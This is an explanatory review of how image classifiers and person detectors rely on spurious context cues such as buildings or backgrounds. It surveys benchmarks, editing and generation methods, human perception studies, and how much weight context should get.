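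The score is again an AUC, which measures how often a network gives "koala" a higher probability for a real koala photograph than for one of the plant photographs, averaged over the 100 features. Three networks trained only on the 1,000 classes scored 0.803, 0.850 and 0.882. Networks first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, with many more classes, scored between 0.893 and 0.921. Some of the cues, including eucalyptus, are classes of their own in the larger version, so those networks had learned separate labels for them.

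The set's main limitation is that Neuhaus and colleagues kept a photograph only if at least two of four chosen classifiers had already mistaken it for the object. The set therefore proves that classifiers make such mistakes on ordinary photographs, but it can't be used to estimate how often they would do so on random pictures of a eucalyptus. It's also harder for those four classifiers than for others. One of the four, which the researchers had also used to find the features and rank the photographs, scored only 0.630.

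A version of Spurious ImageNet for person detection would need photographs of building fronts and woodland with nobody in them. A detector's confidence on these could be compared with its confidence on real people. Choosing the photographs at random would allow an estimate of the false-alarm rate. Adding photographs with neither buildings nor people would give the hallucination gap, which Spurious ImageNet can't provide because all its photographs contain the cue or the object.

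### Familiar objects in unusual places

For *FOCUS*, Kattakinda and Feizi (2022) looked for objects outside their usual surroundings. They typed queries such as "car in rain" into search engines and collected about 37,000 photographs of ten kinds of vehicle and animal. Paid workers then checked the object in each photograph and recorded the time of day, the weather and the location, such as forest, street or indoors. About 21,000 photographs remained, and roughly a third had at least one uncommon attribute.

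The researchers tested eight networks and, for each attribute, measured how much less accurate each network was on photographs where the attribute was uncommon than on those where it was common. The gap was 15 to 20 points for location, 17 to 23 for weather and 0 to 12 for time of day. CLIP, the model that learned from captions, had the smallest gap for location and none for time of day.

These gaps reflect other difficulties as well as missing context. Snow and fog change the scene around a car, but they also hide part of the car. The attributes also overlap. The networks did better on some objects at night than during the day, and Kattakinda and Feizi explain that most of the rain, snow and fog appears in daytime photographs, where it may have lowered scores more than darkness did at night. Comparing day with night only in clear weather would remove that problem.

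Some of the errors are also debatable. ImageNet networks give one label per photograph, and one network labeled a picture taken out at sea "seashore". That label doesn't show that the network would have missed the object in a direct test for it. A yes-or-no test for people would avoid this ambiguity.

FOCUS contains no people and no photographs of empty streets or forests, so it can measure something like a recall gap but not a hallucination gap. Its search method would work well for person detection, though, because queries such as "person in forest" and "empty street" would fill the rare groups faster than sampling from a general collection. Researchers would have to match the photographs carefully, because search engines may return a portrait for one query and a distant figure for another.

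### Planting the cue in the training set

All these tests examine models whose training data was not selected to contain particular links. In a stronger experiment, researchers would select training photographs in which buildings or trees predict people, then test the model on unedited photographs from all four groups. There appears to be no published dataset built this way. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* discusses datasets with other kinds of deliberate cues, such as coloured patches that researchers added to images of certain classes.

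The closest experiments test models on objects other than people. *Discover and Cure* (2023), which proposes a method for reducing spurious correlations, trains models to tell cats from dogs using photographs from a collection called MetaShift. The training set has 231 cats with sofas, 380 cats with beds, 145 dogs with benches and 367 dogs with bikes. The 460 test photographs show 201 cats and 259 dogs with shelves. They measure how well a model performs without its usual cues, but they include no cats with bikes or dogs with sofas, so they don't test cues that point to the wrong animal. A model that relied on the training cues would have to guess on the shelf photographs, but it would confidently label a cat beside a bike as a dog.

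*Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) uses a design that would be easier to adapt to photographs of people. Its photographs come from NICO++, which labels each one with an object and a context, such as grass, rock or water. The researchers picked one object and one context, and trained networks with different numbers of photographs that combined them. They then tested each network on photographs with the context but not the object, and counted how often it named the object anyway. They compared the results with those of a network that had seen no such combination, and concluded that networks can pick up natural cues even when the examples are rare.

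For people and buildings, researchers could use the sampling method described earlier to choose two training sets of the same size, one with no link and one where 95% of the building photographs contain a person. They would train a model on each set and run both models on the same four-group test. Suppose the recall gap was 6 points without the link and 20 points with it. The test photographs would be the same for both models, with people equally small and badly lit, so most of the 14-point difference would probably come from the planted link, either with buildings themselves or with things that often accompany them, such as pavements. The 6-point gap could reflect harder photographs or a link the network had learned from ImageNet before this training.

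## What do edited and generated images add, and what do they distort?

The four-group test compares photographs of different people, who may differ in ways that matching doesn't remove. Editing avoids this problem. If a researcher removes the shop from a photograph of a woman standing outside it, her size, pose and clothes stay the same. If a model detected her before the edit and misses her afterwards, the edit must have caused the miss.

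Pairs also give slightly more precise results. In the earlier example, a model found 95 of 100 people near buildings and 80 of 100 others, and the 15-point gap had a margin of about 9 points. Suppose the same 100 people now appear with and without their building, and removing it makes the model miss 16 people it had found and find 1 it had missed. The gap is again 15 points, but the margin depends on how many answers changed:

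$$1.96\times\frac{\sqrt{16+1-(16-1)^2/100}}{100}\approx 0.075$$

or about 7.5 points. The catch is that an edit removes the shop and also leaves a mark of its own, and the model may react to either.

### Four ways to change the surroundings

Masking covers part of the picture with a flat colour, usually black or grey. It leaves every other pixel unchanged, but the patch often keeps the outline of whatever it hides, so a masked house with a pitched roof still looks like a house.

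Inpainting replaces the masked part of an image with scenery that a second network generates. Removing a building this way is much harder than removing a handbag, because the building may fill nearly half the image and be visible between strands of someone's hair. The edited image can have unnaturally smooth texture or still contain the removed object's shadow.

When a person is cut from one photograph and pasted onto another, the edges, lighting and scale may look wrong. A fair test pastes each person onto both a street and a field, so that both images have these flaws. If an untouched street photograph were compared with a pasted field image, any difference in detection could come from the field or from the pasting.

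Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019, follows this principle. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto land or water scenes from another. In the training set, about 95% of the birds are on the matching background. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. Every picture is a composite, so a cut edge doesn't reveal the kind of bird. But the designers chose how strongly to link bird and background, and *Escaping the SpuriVerse* describes such correlations as contrived. Training methods also achieved much larger gains on Waterbirds than on NOOCH's ordinary photographs, which is a reason not to rely on Waterbirds alone.

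An image generator draws the whole picture from a written description, so it leaves no cut edges and can show combinations that nobody has photographed. However, asking for "a person on a street" and "a person in a forest" normally produces two different people, whereas editing can put the same person in both scenes. The generator also learned from photographs, so it may add usual surroundings that the description doesn't mention, or draw unfamiliar combinations less well.

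### Covering up the tennis player

Plumb and colleagues developed SPIRE, a method based on such edits. To find out whether a model relies on people to recognise tennis rackets, they take photographs that show both, cover the people, and count how often the model's prediction about the racket changes. The racket stays in view, so the correct label is the same. For a ResNet-18 network trained on COCO, the prediction changed 63% of the time.

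They repeated this for every pair of object classes that appeared together in at least 25 training photographs, about 2,700 pairs in all. In 29 pairs, hiding one object changed the answer about the other at least 40% of the time.

The model's accuracy on ordinary photographs, 86.6% for rackets with people and 41.2% for rackets without, supports the racket result. If the model was also right about 86.6% of the photographs before the edit, changing 63% of its answers would lower its accuracy to between 24% and 50%, depending on how many wrong answers the edit corrected. The 41.2% accuracy on real photographs without people falls within that range.

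The edits also showed that the model relied on the player to detect the racket in one photograph, although a heat map of important pixels had suggested that it did not use the player. The model missed the racket when the researchers removed the player, and still reported a racket when they removed the racket and left the player.

The obvious remedy is to add the edited photographs to the training set. But each of them contains both a grey box and a racket, so a model could learn that grey boxes mean rackets. SPIRE avoids this by making several kinds of edit. When half the images contain the target and half contain the cue, it makes each of four edits with probability

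$$\frac{2p-1}{2p}$$

where *p* is the chance that an image with the cue contains the target. In the invented dataset of people and buildings, *p* is 0.8 and the probability is 0.375. SPIRE would therefore take the 400 images with both and add 150 copies without the building and 150 without the person. From the 400 images with neither, it would make 150 copies with an added person and 150 with an added building.

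| Image group | Original | After SPIRE | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Person only | 100 | 400 | 300 |
| Building only | 100 | 400 | 300 |
| Neither | 400 | 400 | 600 |

After SPIRE, half the images contain a person, whether or not they contain a building. A person also appears in half of the images with something removed and half of those with something added, so the marks left by editing don't predict the label either. The last column shows an earlier method, QCEC, which randomly removes either the person or the building from every image that contains at least one of them. After QCEC, a person would still appear in 57% of images with a building and 33% of those without. Only a third of the edited images would contain a person, so a grey box would become evidence that no person is present.

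COCO needs a different calculation because only about 3% of its images show a racket. In 10,000 images with COCO's proportions, 297 would show a racket and a person, 3 only a racket, 5,103 only a person and 4,597 neither. SPIRE adds *δ* images of rackets with the people hidden and *δ* images of people with the rackets hidden, choosing *δ* so that rackets become equally common with and without people:

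$$\frac{297}{5400+\delta}=\frac{3+\delta}{4600+\delta}$$

This gives about 252 of each.

Plumb and colleagues tested the retrained models only on unedited photographs, because a model that had learned to recognise the marks left by editing could have scored well on edited ones without getting any better at recognising rackets. If a group had too few photographs, they added more from Google Images until it had at least 30.

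The improvement on COCO was modest. For the affected objects, average precision on a balanced mix of the four groups rose from 46.2 to 47.3. The recall gap shrank by 14.2% and the hallucination gap by 28.1%, both averaged over possible thresholds. Mean average precision on ordinary COCO images fell from 64.1 to 63.7. Without further training, the models also improved on two collections of photographs of objects in unusual contexts, from 38.9 to 41.3 on UnRel and from 20.3 to 20.7 on SpatialSense. These gains had standard deviations of 1.3 and 0.5 points, respectively, across eight runs, so a single retraining could easily produce no gain on SpatialSense.

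SPIRE had a much larger effect on a classifier that distinguished runways from streets. Hiding the aeroplanes changed 50.7% of its answers for runway images. Removing an aeroplane doesn't turn a runway into a street, so the researchers couldn't balance the grey boxes between the two labels, and the boxes became as closely linked to runways as aeroplanes had been. Even so, average precision on the balanced mix rose from 48.9 to 83.2. The test photographs had no grey boxes, so learning to use them couldn't have helped the model.

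### When the hole changes the answer

The 63% figure comes from testing a network on partly covered pictures, which such networks handle badly. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) removed small squares from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and compared two kinds of network. A ResNet-50 slides filters across the image and needs input at every position, so they painted the squares black. ViT-S, a vision transformer, cuts each image into patches and processes them as a set, so they could leave patches out.

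When the researchers blacked out half the image at random, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least prominent parts first, and once a quarter of the image was gone, most had little to do with the original object. The transformer's predictions stayed the same for longer and usually changed to something related.

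The ResNet behaved similarly when the researchers filled the squares with the dataset's average colour, a random colour or random pixels instead of black. Blurring the squares disturbed the ResNet less, but people could still roughly recognise entirely blurred pictures, so blurring doesn't really remove an object. Retraining the ResNet on images with half the squares blacked out largely fixed its reaction to missing squares, but retraining produces a new model, which may rely on different cues from the original.

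Jain and colleagues then removed people from 21,634 COCO photographs by taking out the area inside each "person" box, except where it overlapped another object's box. They compared the other objects that each network predicted before and after, dividing the number predicted both times by the number predicted at least once. For example, a network that first predicted a racket, a ball and a chair, and then only the ball and the chair, would score two-thirds. The transformer's predictions stayed more consistent than the ResNet's.

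This comparison changed both the network and the removal method, since the ResNet received images with black areas and the transformer received fewer patches. On ImageNet, the researchers also tested the transformer with black squares. These disrupted the transformer much less than the ResNet, but more than leaving the patches out did, so both the network and the removal method matter. The transformer may still use people as a cue. If a player had helped it to recognise a racket, removing the player should have changed its answer.

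A useful control would cover an equally large part of the picture that contains neither the target nor the cue. If hiding people changed 63% of racket predictions and hiding a patch of grass or wall of the same size changed 20%, the 43-point difference would be a better estimate of reliance on people. The racket result has unedited photographs to back it up, but a pair like people and toothbrushes, which have almost no statistical link in COCO, needs this control more. (Plumb and colleagues do say that they verified the patterns they found.)

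Holes are an even bigger problem in tests of buildings. Removing a building that fills 40% of the picture leaves a hole much larger than the quarter of the image that was enough to disrupt the ResNet's predictions. The bias was weaker for a few large squares than for many small ones, so a single large hole might have less effect than its area suggests. Even so, a person detector that fails on such a picture could be reacting to the hole rather than to the building's absence.

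### Pasting objects into new scenes

*ContextShift* (June 2026) avoids holes by giving objects a new background. Its 131,885 edited images come from 4,952 COCO photographs. The researchers tested five detectors, including the older Faster R-CNN and the recent YOLO26M. In some images, they replaced everything around the objects with a plain colour, a gradient or blurry noise. In a further test, they pasted single objects onto photographs from Places365, a collection of scenes sorted by category.

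They rated how well each object fits each kind of scene with normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which divides the PMI introduced earlier by the largest value it could take:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}=\frac{\mathrm{PMI}}{-\log_2 P(\text{object and scene})}$$

The score ranges from −1 (never together) through 0 (no link) to 1 (always together). People and buildings in the invented dataset score 0.68/1.32, or about 0.51. In Places365, pizza scores 0.87 with pizzerias and −0.18 with Zen gardens.

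| New background | Change in missed objects | Change in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Solid colour | +13% | −41% |
| Gradient | +20% | −37% |
| Blurry noise | +32% | −52% |
| Natural scene | +90% to +227% | −33% to −61% |

The first three rows are averages over the five detectors, and the last row gives the range across them. Results were far worse for natural scenes than for plain colours, but the natural-scene test used a different set of 1,079 photographs, each with a single object. The percentages also depend on how many objects the detectors missed to begin with. Going from 5 misses to 15 is a 200% increase, while going from 40 to 53 is an increase of about 32%, even though it adds more misses. Average precision in natural scenes fell by only 7% to 22%.

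False alarms fell partly because the researchers chose scenes in which a detector had found no objects, so there was little to mistake for something else.

The detectors missed most of these objects because they put no reasonably placed box around them, rather than because they scored a box below the threshold. In the fifth of cases where object and scene fitted worst, the share of objects with a reasonably placed box, however low its confidence, fell by 22.5%. Where a box remained, its confidence fell by only 3.3%. Lowering the threshold would therefore recover only some of the missed objects. The earlier calculation treated context as an adjustment to the odds that a dark smudge is a person, but in an unfamiliar scene these detectors often seem not to consider the smudge as a candidate.

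Detection was best when the object and scene had almost no statistical link, and somewhat worse when the object fitted the scene very well. The researchers suggest that detectors associate a familiar scene with a particular object size, position or lighting, which a pasted object doesn't match.

The researchers found a similar pattern in unedited photographs. They scored 36,335 objects in COCO on how well each fitted its type of scene, then divided them into five equal groups. Compared with the middle group, average precision was 23% to 35% lower for the worst-fitting objects and 6% to 14% lower for the best-fitting ones. Pasting can't explain these differences, but the groups may also differ in how small or hidden their objects are.

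The researchers also edited objects within their original scenes and filled the gaps with a network called LaMa. Rotating an object increased misses by 94%, and shrinking it increased them by 106%. But a rotated object looks different and a shrunken one has fewer pixels, so these tests measure more than context. Moving an object elsewhere in the picture comes closer to changing only the context, and it lowered average precision by about 6%.

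The natural-scene test covers 30 classes, mainly vehicles, animals, furniture and outdoor objects, and its main results don't report people separately. The method would work well for people, since Places365 includes both streets and forests. Pasting the same people onto both would give a paired test of whether the background affects detection, which is the most important question for person detection.

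### Generating combinations that nobody photographed

Some objects never appear together in COCO, so its photographs can't be used to test those combinations. STRANGE-Bench (November 2026) covers such combinations with 5,523 generated pictures. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes how each picture combines a main object with up to five others that appear with it often, rarely or never in COCO. A language model writes a caption that gives each object a position, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large draws the scene up to three times. A segmentation model, SAM3, must then find every requested object, while other detectors check for unrequested ones. Only 44.6% of the scenes passed.

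The researchers also sorted real COCO photographs by whether an object appeared with typical or atypical companions, which left 465 typical and 389 atypical images. The table gives the difference in score between typical and atypical cases. The value for generated images is an average over scenes with zero to four companions. Different kinds of model use different scores, so only the two values within a row are comparable.

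| Model | Gap on real photographs | Gap on generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO, a detector trained on COCO | 9.2 | 6.3 |
| Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| DINOv3, with only a final layer trained on COCO | 8.6 | 23.9 |
| DINOv3, fully fine-tuned on COCO | 5.5 | 22.2 |
| CLIP | 9.5 | 10.8 |
| OpenCLIP, a version with more training data | 11.0 | 14.7 |

The fifth family is language models that accept images. Its representative, LLaVA-OneVision, had smaller gaps on the generated pictures. More training data didn't help CLIP or DINO on them. Larger versions of these models had smaller gaps, but some gap remained.

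The gap in scores between scenes with typical and atypical companions was smaller on generated pictures than on real ones for the two detectors, but much larger for DINOv3. DINOv3 is used here as a classifier that judges the whole image, so companions may affect it more. After full fine-tuning, it scored 88.6 in scenes with four typical companions and 48.0 in scenes with four atypical ones. Co-DINO scored 85.5 and 77.3.

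The filtering probably reduced these gaps. The researchers kept a picture only if SAM3 could find every object, so they may have removed pictures of objects that are hard to recognise alongside objects they rarely appear with. Grounding DINO has a further advantage because the researchers also used it to reject pictures in which it detected extra objects, and some of those detections may have been false positives.

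People could recognise the main objects in the strange pictures. Gairola and colleagues asked people to list what they saw in an earlier version of the set. They named the main object in 98.3% of pictures where it appeared alone and 97.3% of those where it appeared with objects that COCO never shows with it. On the same pictures, the fine-tuned DINOv3 fell from 98.0% to 67.0%. However, networks can react to flaws in the drawing that people ignore.

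Changing only the background had little effect on most of the models. With no companions, an unusual background lowered Co-DINO's score by 2.9 points and slightly raised the scores of Grounding DINO and the fine-tuned DINOv3, but DINOv3 with only a final layer trained lost 10.8 points. The small effects seem to conflict with the many misses in *ContextShift*, but the captions for STRANGE-Bench specify that every object should be fully visible, and context should matter less when an object is clear. Pasting may also have made the objects in *ContextShift* harder to detect.

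The researchers then trained models on COCO photographs with extra objects pasted in, favouring unusual combinations, together with 7,805 generated scenes. The fine-tuned DINOv3's gap went from 22.2 points to −0.8 on the generated images in STRANGE-Bench, but only from 5.5 to 3.9 on real photographs. Co-DINO's gap fell from 6.3 to 1.0 on STRANGE-Bench and from 9.2 to 8.8 on real photographs. Testing only on generated images would therefore make the problem look nearly solved.

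Familiarity with the generator's style explains little of this for DINOv3, because pasting in only real objects had already cut its gap on generated pictures to 4.3 points. The training may have removed most of the dependence on companions, and the remaining gap on real photographs may come from smaller or partly hidden objects in the atypical group. Or the training may have helped only with large, clear objects like those in the generated scenes. Comparing real photographs whose objects are matched for size and visibility would help show which explanation is right.

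STRANGE-Bench provides little evidence about people. The researchers spread the main objects evenly over COCO's 80 classes, so each level of the test has only about three to six pictures with a person as the main object, and those pictures get no separate score. People appear with almost every other kind of object in COCO, so for "person" and ten other common classes, the researchers sometimes had to use objects that rarely appear with the main object instead of ones that never do. The 80 classes also don't include buildings or trees, which appear only as part of the background.

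### Matching real mistakes with generated copies

SpuriVerse (2025) starts with 11,225 questions about real photographs that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and human reviewers narrowed these to 194 mistakes that a misleading cue seemed to explain. For each mistake, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without, all with the same correct answer. The researchers kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower with the cue.

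Ten pictures per version is a small sample. If a model was right 80% of the time with or without the cue, its measured accuracy would still drop by at least 30 points by chance in about 8% of cases. If three such models made independent mistakes, at least one would show such a drop in about 22% of cases. Some of the 124 cases may therefore not involve a real shortcut, although human reviewers had already judged them plausible.

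Fifteen models scored between 17% and 35% on the original photographs, where guessing would score 40.7%. They scored between 24% and 50% on generated pictures with the same cues, and between 68% and 85% on ordinary questions. GPT-4o had the lowest score on the originals, which is unsurprising because the photographs were chosen from its mistakes. Its score rose from 17% to 47% on the generated pictures, which were simpler and weren't individually chosen for its errors.

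Training on the generated pictures also helped with real photographs. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, improved from 35.2% to 78.4% on photographs with cues that it hadn't seen in training. Training on the real photographs alone raised its score only to 45.6%, but there were ten times as many generated pictures. Training on the generated pictures also lowered its score on ordinary questions by about 14%. The model may have learned to use the images more carefully, or just to avoid the most obvious answer.

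Many of the questions are about people, but mostly about what they are doing. Models wrongly answered that a person walking with ski poles was skiing, or that somebody near a lake was wet. The mannequin mentioned earlier is the closest example to a false alarm in person detection, and the misleading cue there is its own shape.

### What to conclude when the results disagree

Researchers need an edited version of a photograph to claim that a model missed a particular person in it because the building was missing. Unedited photographs can show that the model misses more people away from buildings, but not how changing the background would affect its detection of that person. Researchers may also need edits to test rare combinations, because a collection might contain only a handful of people in a forest at night.

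Estimating how often a model will fail in use requires unedited photographs taken where it will work. These photographs also test a remedy better than edited images do, particularly if the remedy involved training the model on edited images.

A paired test of whether detectors rely on buildings to find people needs a control for the editing itself. Researchers could make two edited copies of each photograph, one replacing the building with a generated field and the other replacing it with a different generated building. If a detector found 95 of 100 people in the original photographs, 90 with the new building and 80 with the field, about 5 percentage points of the loss would come from the editing and 10 from losing the building. None of these studies reports such a test for people.

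If the edits have a large effect but the unedited photographs show almost no gap, the first explanation to check is the marks left by editing, which the second building would reveal. But the unedited photographs can also hide a real dependence if the people near buildings are smaller. In that case, comparing people of the same size should reveal the gap.

The reverse result, a large gap in unedited photographs but little effect from editing, suggests that the people themselves differ, for instance in pose or lighting. It could also mean that the edit removed the wrong cue. With the shop gone, the woman is still on a pavement beside a parked car, and the model may have been relying on the pavement, the car or both. Removing them one at a time, and then together, would test this.

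## When should a person detector use context?

A detector that relies partly on the pavement to find a woman outside a shop isn't necessarily faulty. People walk on pavements, and if she were far away in heavy rain, the pavement might be some of the best evidence available. It is harder to decide how much weight the surroundings should get, and whether they should ever outweigh a clearly visible figure.

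### What the surroundings add

In a small or blurred picture, a pedestrian can look just like a post or a shadow. Parikh, Zitnick and Chen (2011) found that people viewing low-resolution images recognised hidden objects from the surroundings alone about as accurately as they recognised objects from appearance alone. A detector that ignored the surroundings in such pictures would discard a lot of information.

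Person detectors used a little context well before neural networks became standard. In *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005), Dalal and Triggs slid a window of 64 by 128 pixels across each image and classified each window by the directions of its edges. The window included about 16 pixels of background on every side of the person. Halving this margin lowered performance by 6% at a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 windows. Enlarging the person within the same window, which also shrinks the margin, lowered performance by about as much, even though it showed the person in more pixels.

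A 16-pixel margin mostly shows where the body ends and little of what kind of place the person is in. This detector relied heavily on the contrast between a person's outline and the background, so the result supports looking at the whole outline more than it supports using buildings to predict people.

In *An Empirical Study of Context in Object Detection*, Divvala, Hoiem and colleagues (2009) used the wider scene to rescore candidate boxes from one of the best detectors of the time. The new scores drew on estimates of whether the scene would contain the object, where the object would stand, and how tall it would look there. Average precision for people rose from 26.4 to 28.7 with the detector's 2007 version and from 36.6 to 39.5 with its 2008 version. A further step, which traced each object's outline and corrected its box, added 8.7 points for the older version and nothing for the newer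 one.

Small objects gained the most. Averaged over 20 classes, precision rose from 6.7 to 12.0 for objects below the median size, but only from 9.3 to 9.7 for larger ones. These figures probably include the outline step. Expected height was the most useful of the three estimates. Mean precision was 18.5 for the detector alone and 20.5 with all three. Leaving out height lowered it to 19.2, while leaving out the chance that the object was present lowered it only to 19.8.

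A later experiment found something similar for people. In *Machine vision benefits from human contextual expectations*, Katti, Peelen and Arun (2019) asked 11 volunteers to rate how likely a person or a car was to appear in each of 650 scenes that contained neither, and to draw a box where they would expect it. The researchers trained a model to predict these answers for new scenes, then combined its predictions with the scores of two neural networks that classified photographs by whether they contained a person.

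The predicted likelihood of a person didn't improve accuracy in detecting people, which stayed at 80.6% for one network and fell from 73.4% to 73.0% for the other. The predicted vertical position raised accuracy to 81.5% and 77.1%, respectively. For cars, likelihood was more useful than vertical position.

Height and position may also be safer cues than buildings. A standing person's apparent height depends on the distance and the camera, which engineers can measure, whereas how often people appear near buildings varies with the town and the time of day.

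### What happens when people see objects out of place

In *Putting visual object recognition in context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) showed volunteers photographs for a fifth of a second and asked them to name the object at a marked position. Some pictures showed only the box around the object. In others, the researchers had pasted the object into a photograph from the same category or a different one. *When Pigs Fly* (Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the share of correct answers for each version.

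| Object size in pixels | Original photograph | Box only | Pasted into a matching scene | Pasted into a wrong scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–32 | 56.0% | 10.1% | 18.8% | 5.9% |
| 56–72 | 66.8% | 38.9% | 48.6% | 22.3% |
| 112–144 | 78.9% | 62.0% | 66.0% | 38.8% |
| 224–288 | 88.7% | 77.4% | 70.7% | 59.0% |

The original scene made people more than five times as accurate on the smallest objects, but helped much less with the largest. At every size, people did worse with a wrong scene than with almost no scene around the object. Pasting caused some of the harm, since even a matching scene lowered accuracy on the largest objects from 77.4% to 70.7%. But accuracy fell almost 12 points further when the scene was wrong, so the surroundings could mislead people even about a large object, at least in a brief glance.

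Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman found that moderately blurring the scene made no difference to the benefit of context, but cutting the surroundings into 16 pieces and shuffling them reduced it. Background textures without a recognisable scene didn't help at all. Bomatter and colleagues found that small household objects floating 25 centimetres above their usual place in a simulated home were slightly harder to name than the same objects against a blank background.

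People can sometimes name an object by guessing from its surroundings, though. Somebody who sees a grey blur on a desk and types "mouse" will often be right without having seen the mouse clearly. *Scene Context Impairs Perception of Semantically Congruent Objects* reports two experiments, with 300 people, and in both people did worse with objects that fitted the scene. One task measured how quickly people noticed a change, and the other was designed to prevent guessing from affecting accuracy. One explanation is that the brain processes expected objects less thoroughly.

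Detecting something may also depend less on the scene than naming it does. In *Face detection in contextual scenes* (Prunty, Jenkins and colleagues, 2024), volunteers took 893 milliseconds to judge a face's sex when it matched the clothes shop in the background and 917 when it didn't, such as a man's face in a women's shop. Another group, who only had to report whether there was a face, took 614 and 615 milliseconds. The second task is closer to person detection, but a face is equally plausible in either kind of shop, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly people would spot somebody where they expected nobody.

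### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

The main argument against using context is that the link between people and their surroundings may not hold where the detector is used. Divvala and colleagues found that context harmed detection most when objects were outside their usual settings, sometimes making the system discard confident, correct detections. Unusual settings may be where a detector is most needed. Lost hikers are often far from paths and buildings, and a driver is less likely to be watching for a pedestrian on a motorway than outside a shop.

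We can include the cost of mistakes in the earlier odds calculation. A detector that wants to keep the expected cost low should report a person when

$$\text{odds from the figure}\times\text{context multiplier}\times\frac{\text{cost of a miss}}{\text{cost of a false alarm}}>1$$

Suppose a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Without context, the detector should report any figure with at least a 5% chance of being a person. In the invented dataset, a building multiplies the odds by 4 and its absence divides them by 4, so the minimum chance based on appearance alone becomes 1.3% near a building and 17% elsewhere.

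Suppose we move this detector to a park where people are as common away from buildings as near them. The minimum should be 5% everywhere, but away from buildings the detector still ignores figures with a 5% to 17% chance of being a person. Lowering the threshold can compensate when a miss is serious, but someone has to know that the link between people and buildings has changed.

The harm done by an error can also depend on the place. If a person is ten times less likely on a motorway than on an ordinary road, but missing one there is ten times as harmful, the two effects cancel out. The detector should then require no more evidence on the motorway than on the ordinary road. Average precision can't reflect this because it counts misses in both places equally.

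### Should context ever overrule a clear figure?

One possible standard would let context settle doubtful cases but not override a clearly visible person. With a moderate link between people and buildings, the odds calculation nearly guarantees this, since a figure that looks 99% like a person still has a 96% chance of being one when no building is present. But if the link is so strong that the absence of a building divides the odds by 19, a figure that looks 95% like a person drops to 50%, and one that looks 90% like a person drops to 32%. These lower probabilities would be the best estimates for photographs like those in the training set, so meeting the standard can require a detector to do slightly worse on its own benchmark.

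Never letting context overrule a strong match would also leave some false alarms that context could remove. Katti and colleagues attribute their improvement partly to accepting weak matches in likely places and partly to rejecting strong matches in unlikely ones. Their examples include box-like shapes on an abbey tower that a network had mistaken for a car, and a farm scene with a tractor but no people.

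A human can judge whether a person is "clearly visible", but the detector has only a score. A mannequin can score as highly as a pedestrian, so a rule that protects high-scoring detections protects both. The rule still seems worthwhile for lamps in a park, where a false alarm wastes a little electricity, but less clearly so for a car that brakes hard whenever it detects a person.

The 2016 analysis of pedestrian errors recommended a taller view of lamp posts, which can remove false alarms without considering what kind of place the photograph shows. The standard could reasonably allow this, because the extra pixels show what the shape is. It would limit only evidence based on where people are expected to appear.

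### Comparing large and small people

One way to check the standard is to calculate the recall gap separately for large and small people. Here are two invented detectors, each tested on equal numbers of large and small people.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Large people near buildings | 99% | 99% |
| Large people elsewhere | 98% | 88% |
| Small people near buildings | 80% | 80% |
| Small people elsewhere | 62% | 72% |

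Detectors A and B both find 89.5% of people near buildings and 80% of people elsewhere, an overall recall gap of 9.5 points. A's gap is 1 point for people who appear large in the image and 18 points for those who appear small, which is what the standard allows. B's gap is 11 points for people who appear large, so it may be missing people who are in plain view. With 400 people in each group, the margin of error for B's 11-point gap would be about 3 points.

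Size is only a rough guide to visibility, since a large figure can be dark or mostly hidden behind a van. A better test would show volunteers only the contents of each box, as in the "box only" pictures above, and ask whether it contains a person. If nine out of ten volunteers recognise a person without the scene, a detector shouldn't need the scene either, and the recall gap for people recognised this way should be close to zero. A search like the one used to build FOCUS could supply enough examples in unusual settings.

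We can also test whether a detector meets this standard by using pictures without people. Context can settle a doubtful case only when the picture contains a figure that might be a person, so a detector shouldn't produce more false alarms on an empty street with nothing resembling a person than on an empty field.

### Judging the object and the scene separately

If one network processes the whole picture, it's hard to limit how much the scene contributes. Bomatter and colleagues built a model that makes one prediction from the object alone and another from the object with its surroundings. It also estimates a confidence *p* in the object-only prediction, then combines the two:

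$$\text{final}=p\times\text{object only}+(1-p)\times\text{object with context}$$

If the object-only prediction gives the correct label 95%, the other prediction gives it 10%, and *p* is 0.9, the result is 86.5%. If *p* is 0.5, the result is 52.5%.

On the largest pasted objects, this model's accuracy was 83.0% with only the box visible and 66.4% in a wrong scene. Most of that loss could come from cut edges and other changes inside the box rather than from a failure to ignore the scene, because the accuracy of a network that saw only the cropped object also fell, from 74.9% to 63.5%.

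Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, separate the two kinds of evidence with a method called RCOR. The detector OWLv2 first finds candidate objects and gives each an "objectness" score *w*, without naming them. A classifier then labels each cropped object, with confidence *p*, and also labels the whole image, with confidence $p_F$. RCOR picks the crop with the highest *w* × *p* and uses its label if

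$$w\,p>w_1\,p_F$$

where $w_1$ is the highest objectness score in the image. Otherwise it uses the label for the whole image.

The table shows the accuracy of a small network, ConvNeXt-Tiny. For the dog breeds, the researchers trained the object-only version on cropped images. In the other rows, the same network classified both the cropped and the whole images.

| Test images | Whole image | Object only | Combined |
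|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| ImageNet classes strongly linked to their backgrounds | 81.3% | 76.4% | 81.3% |
| Animals on common backgrounds | 87.3% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| Animals on rare backgrounds | 71.6% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen because classifiers got them wrong | 10.4% | 30.0% | 25.6% |
| Generated dogs whose backgrounds change between training and test | 37.9% | 94.3% | 83.0% |

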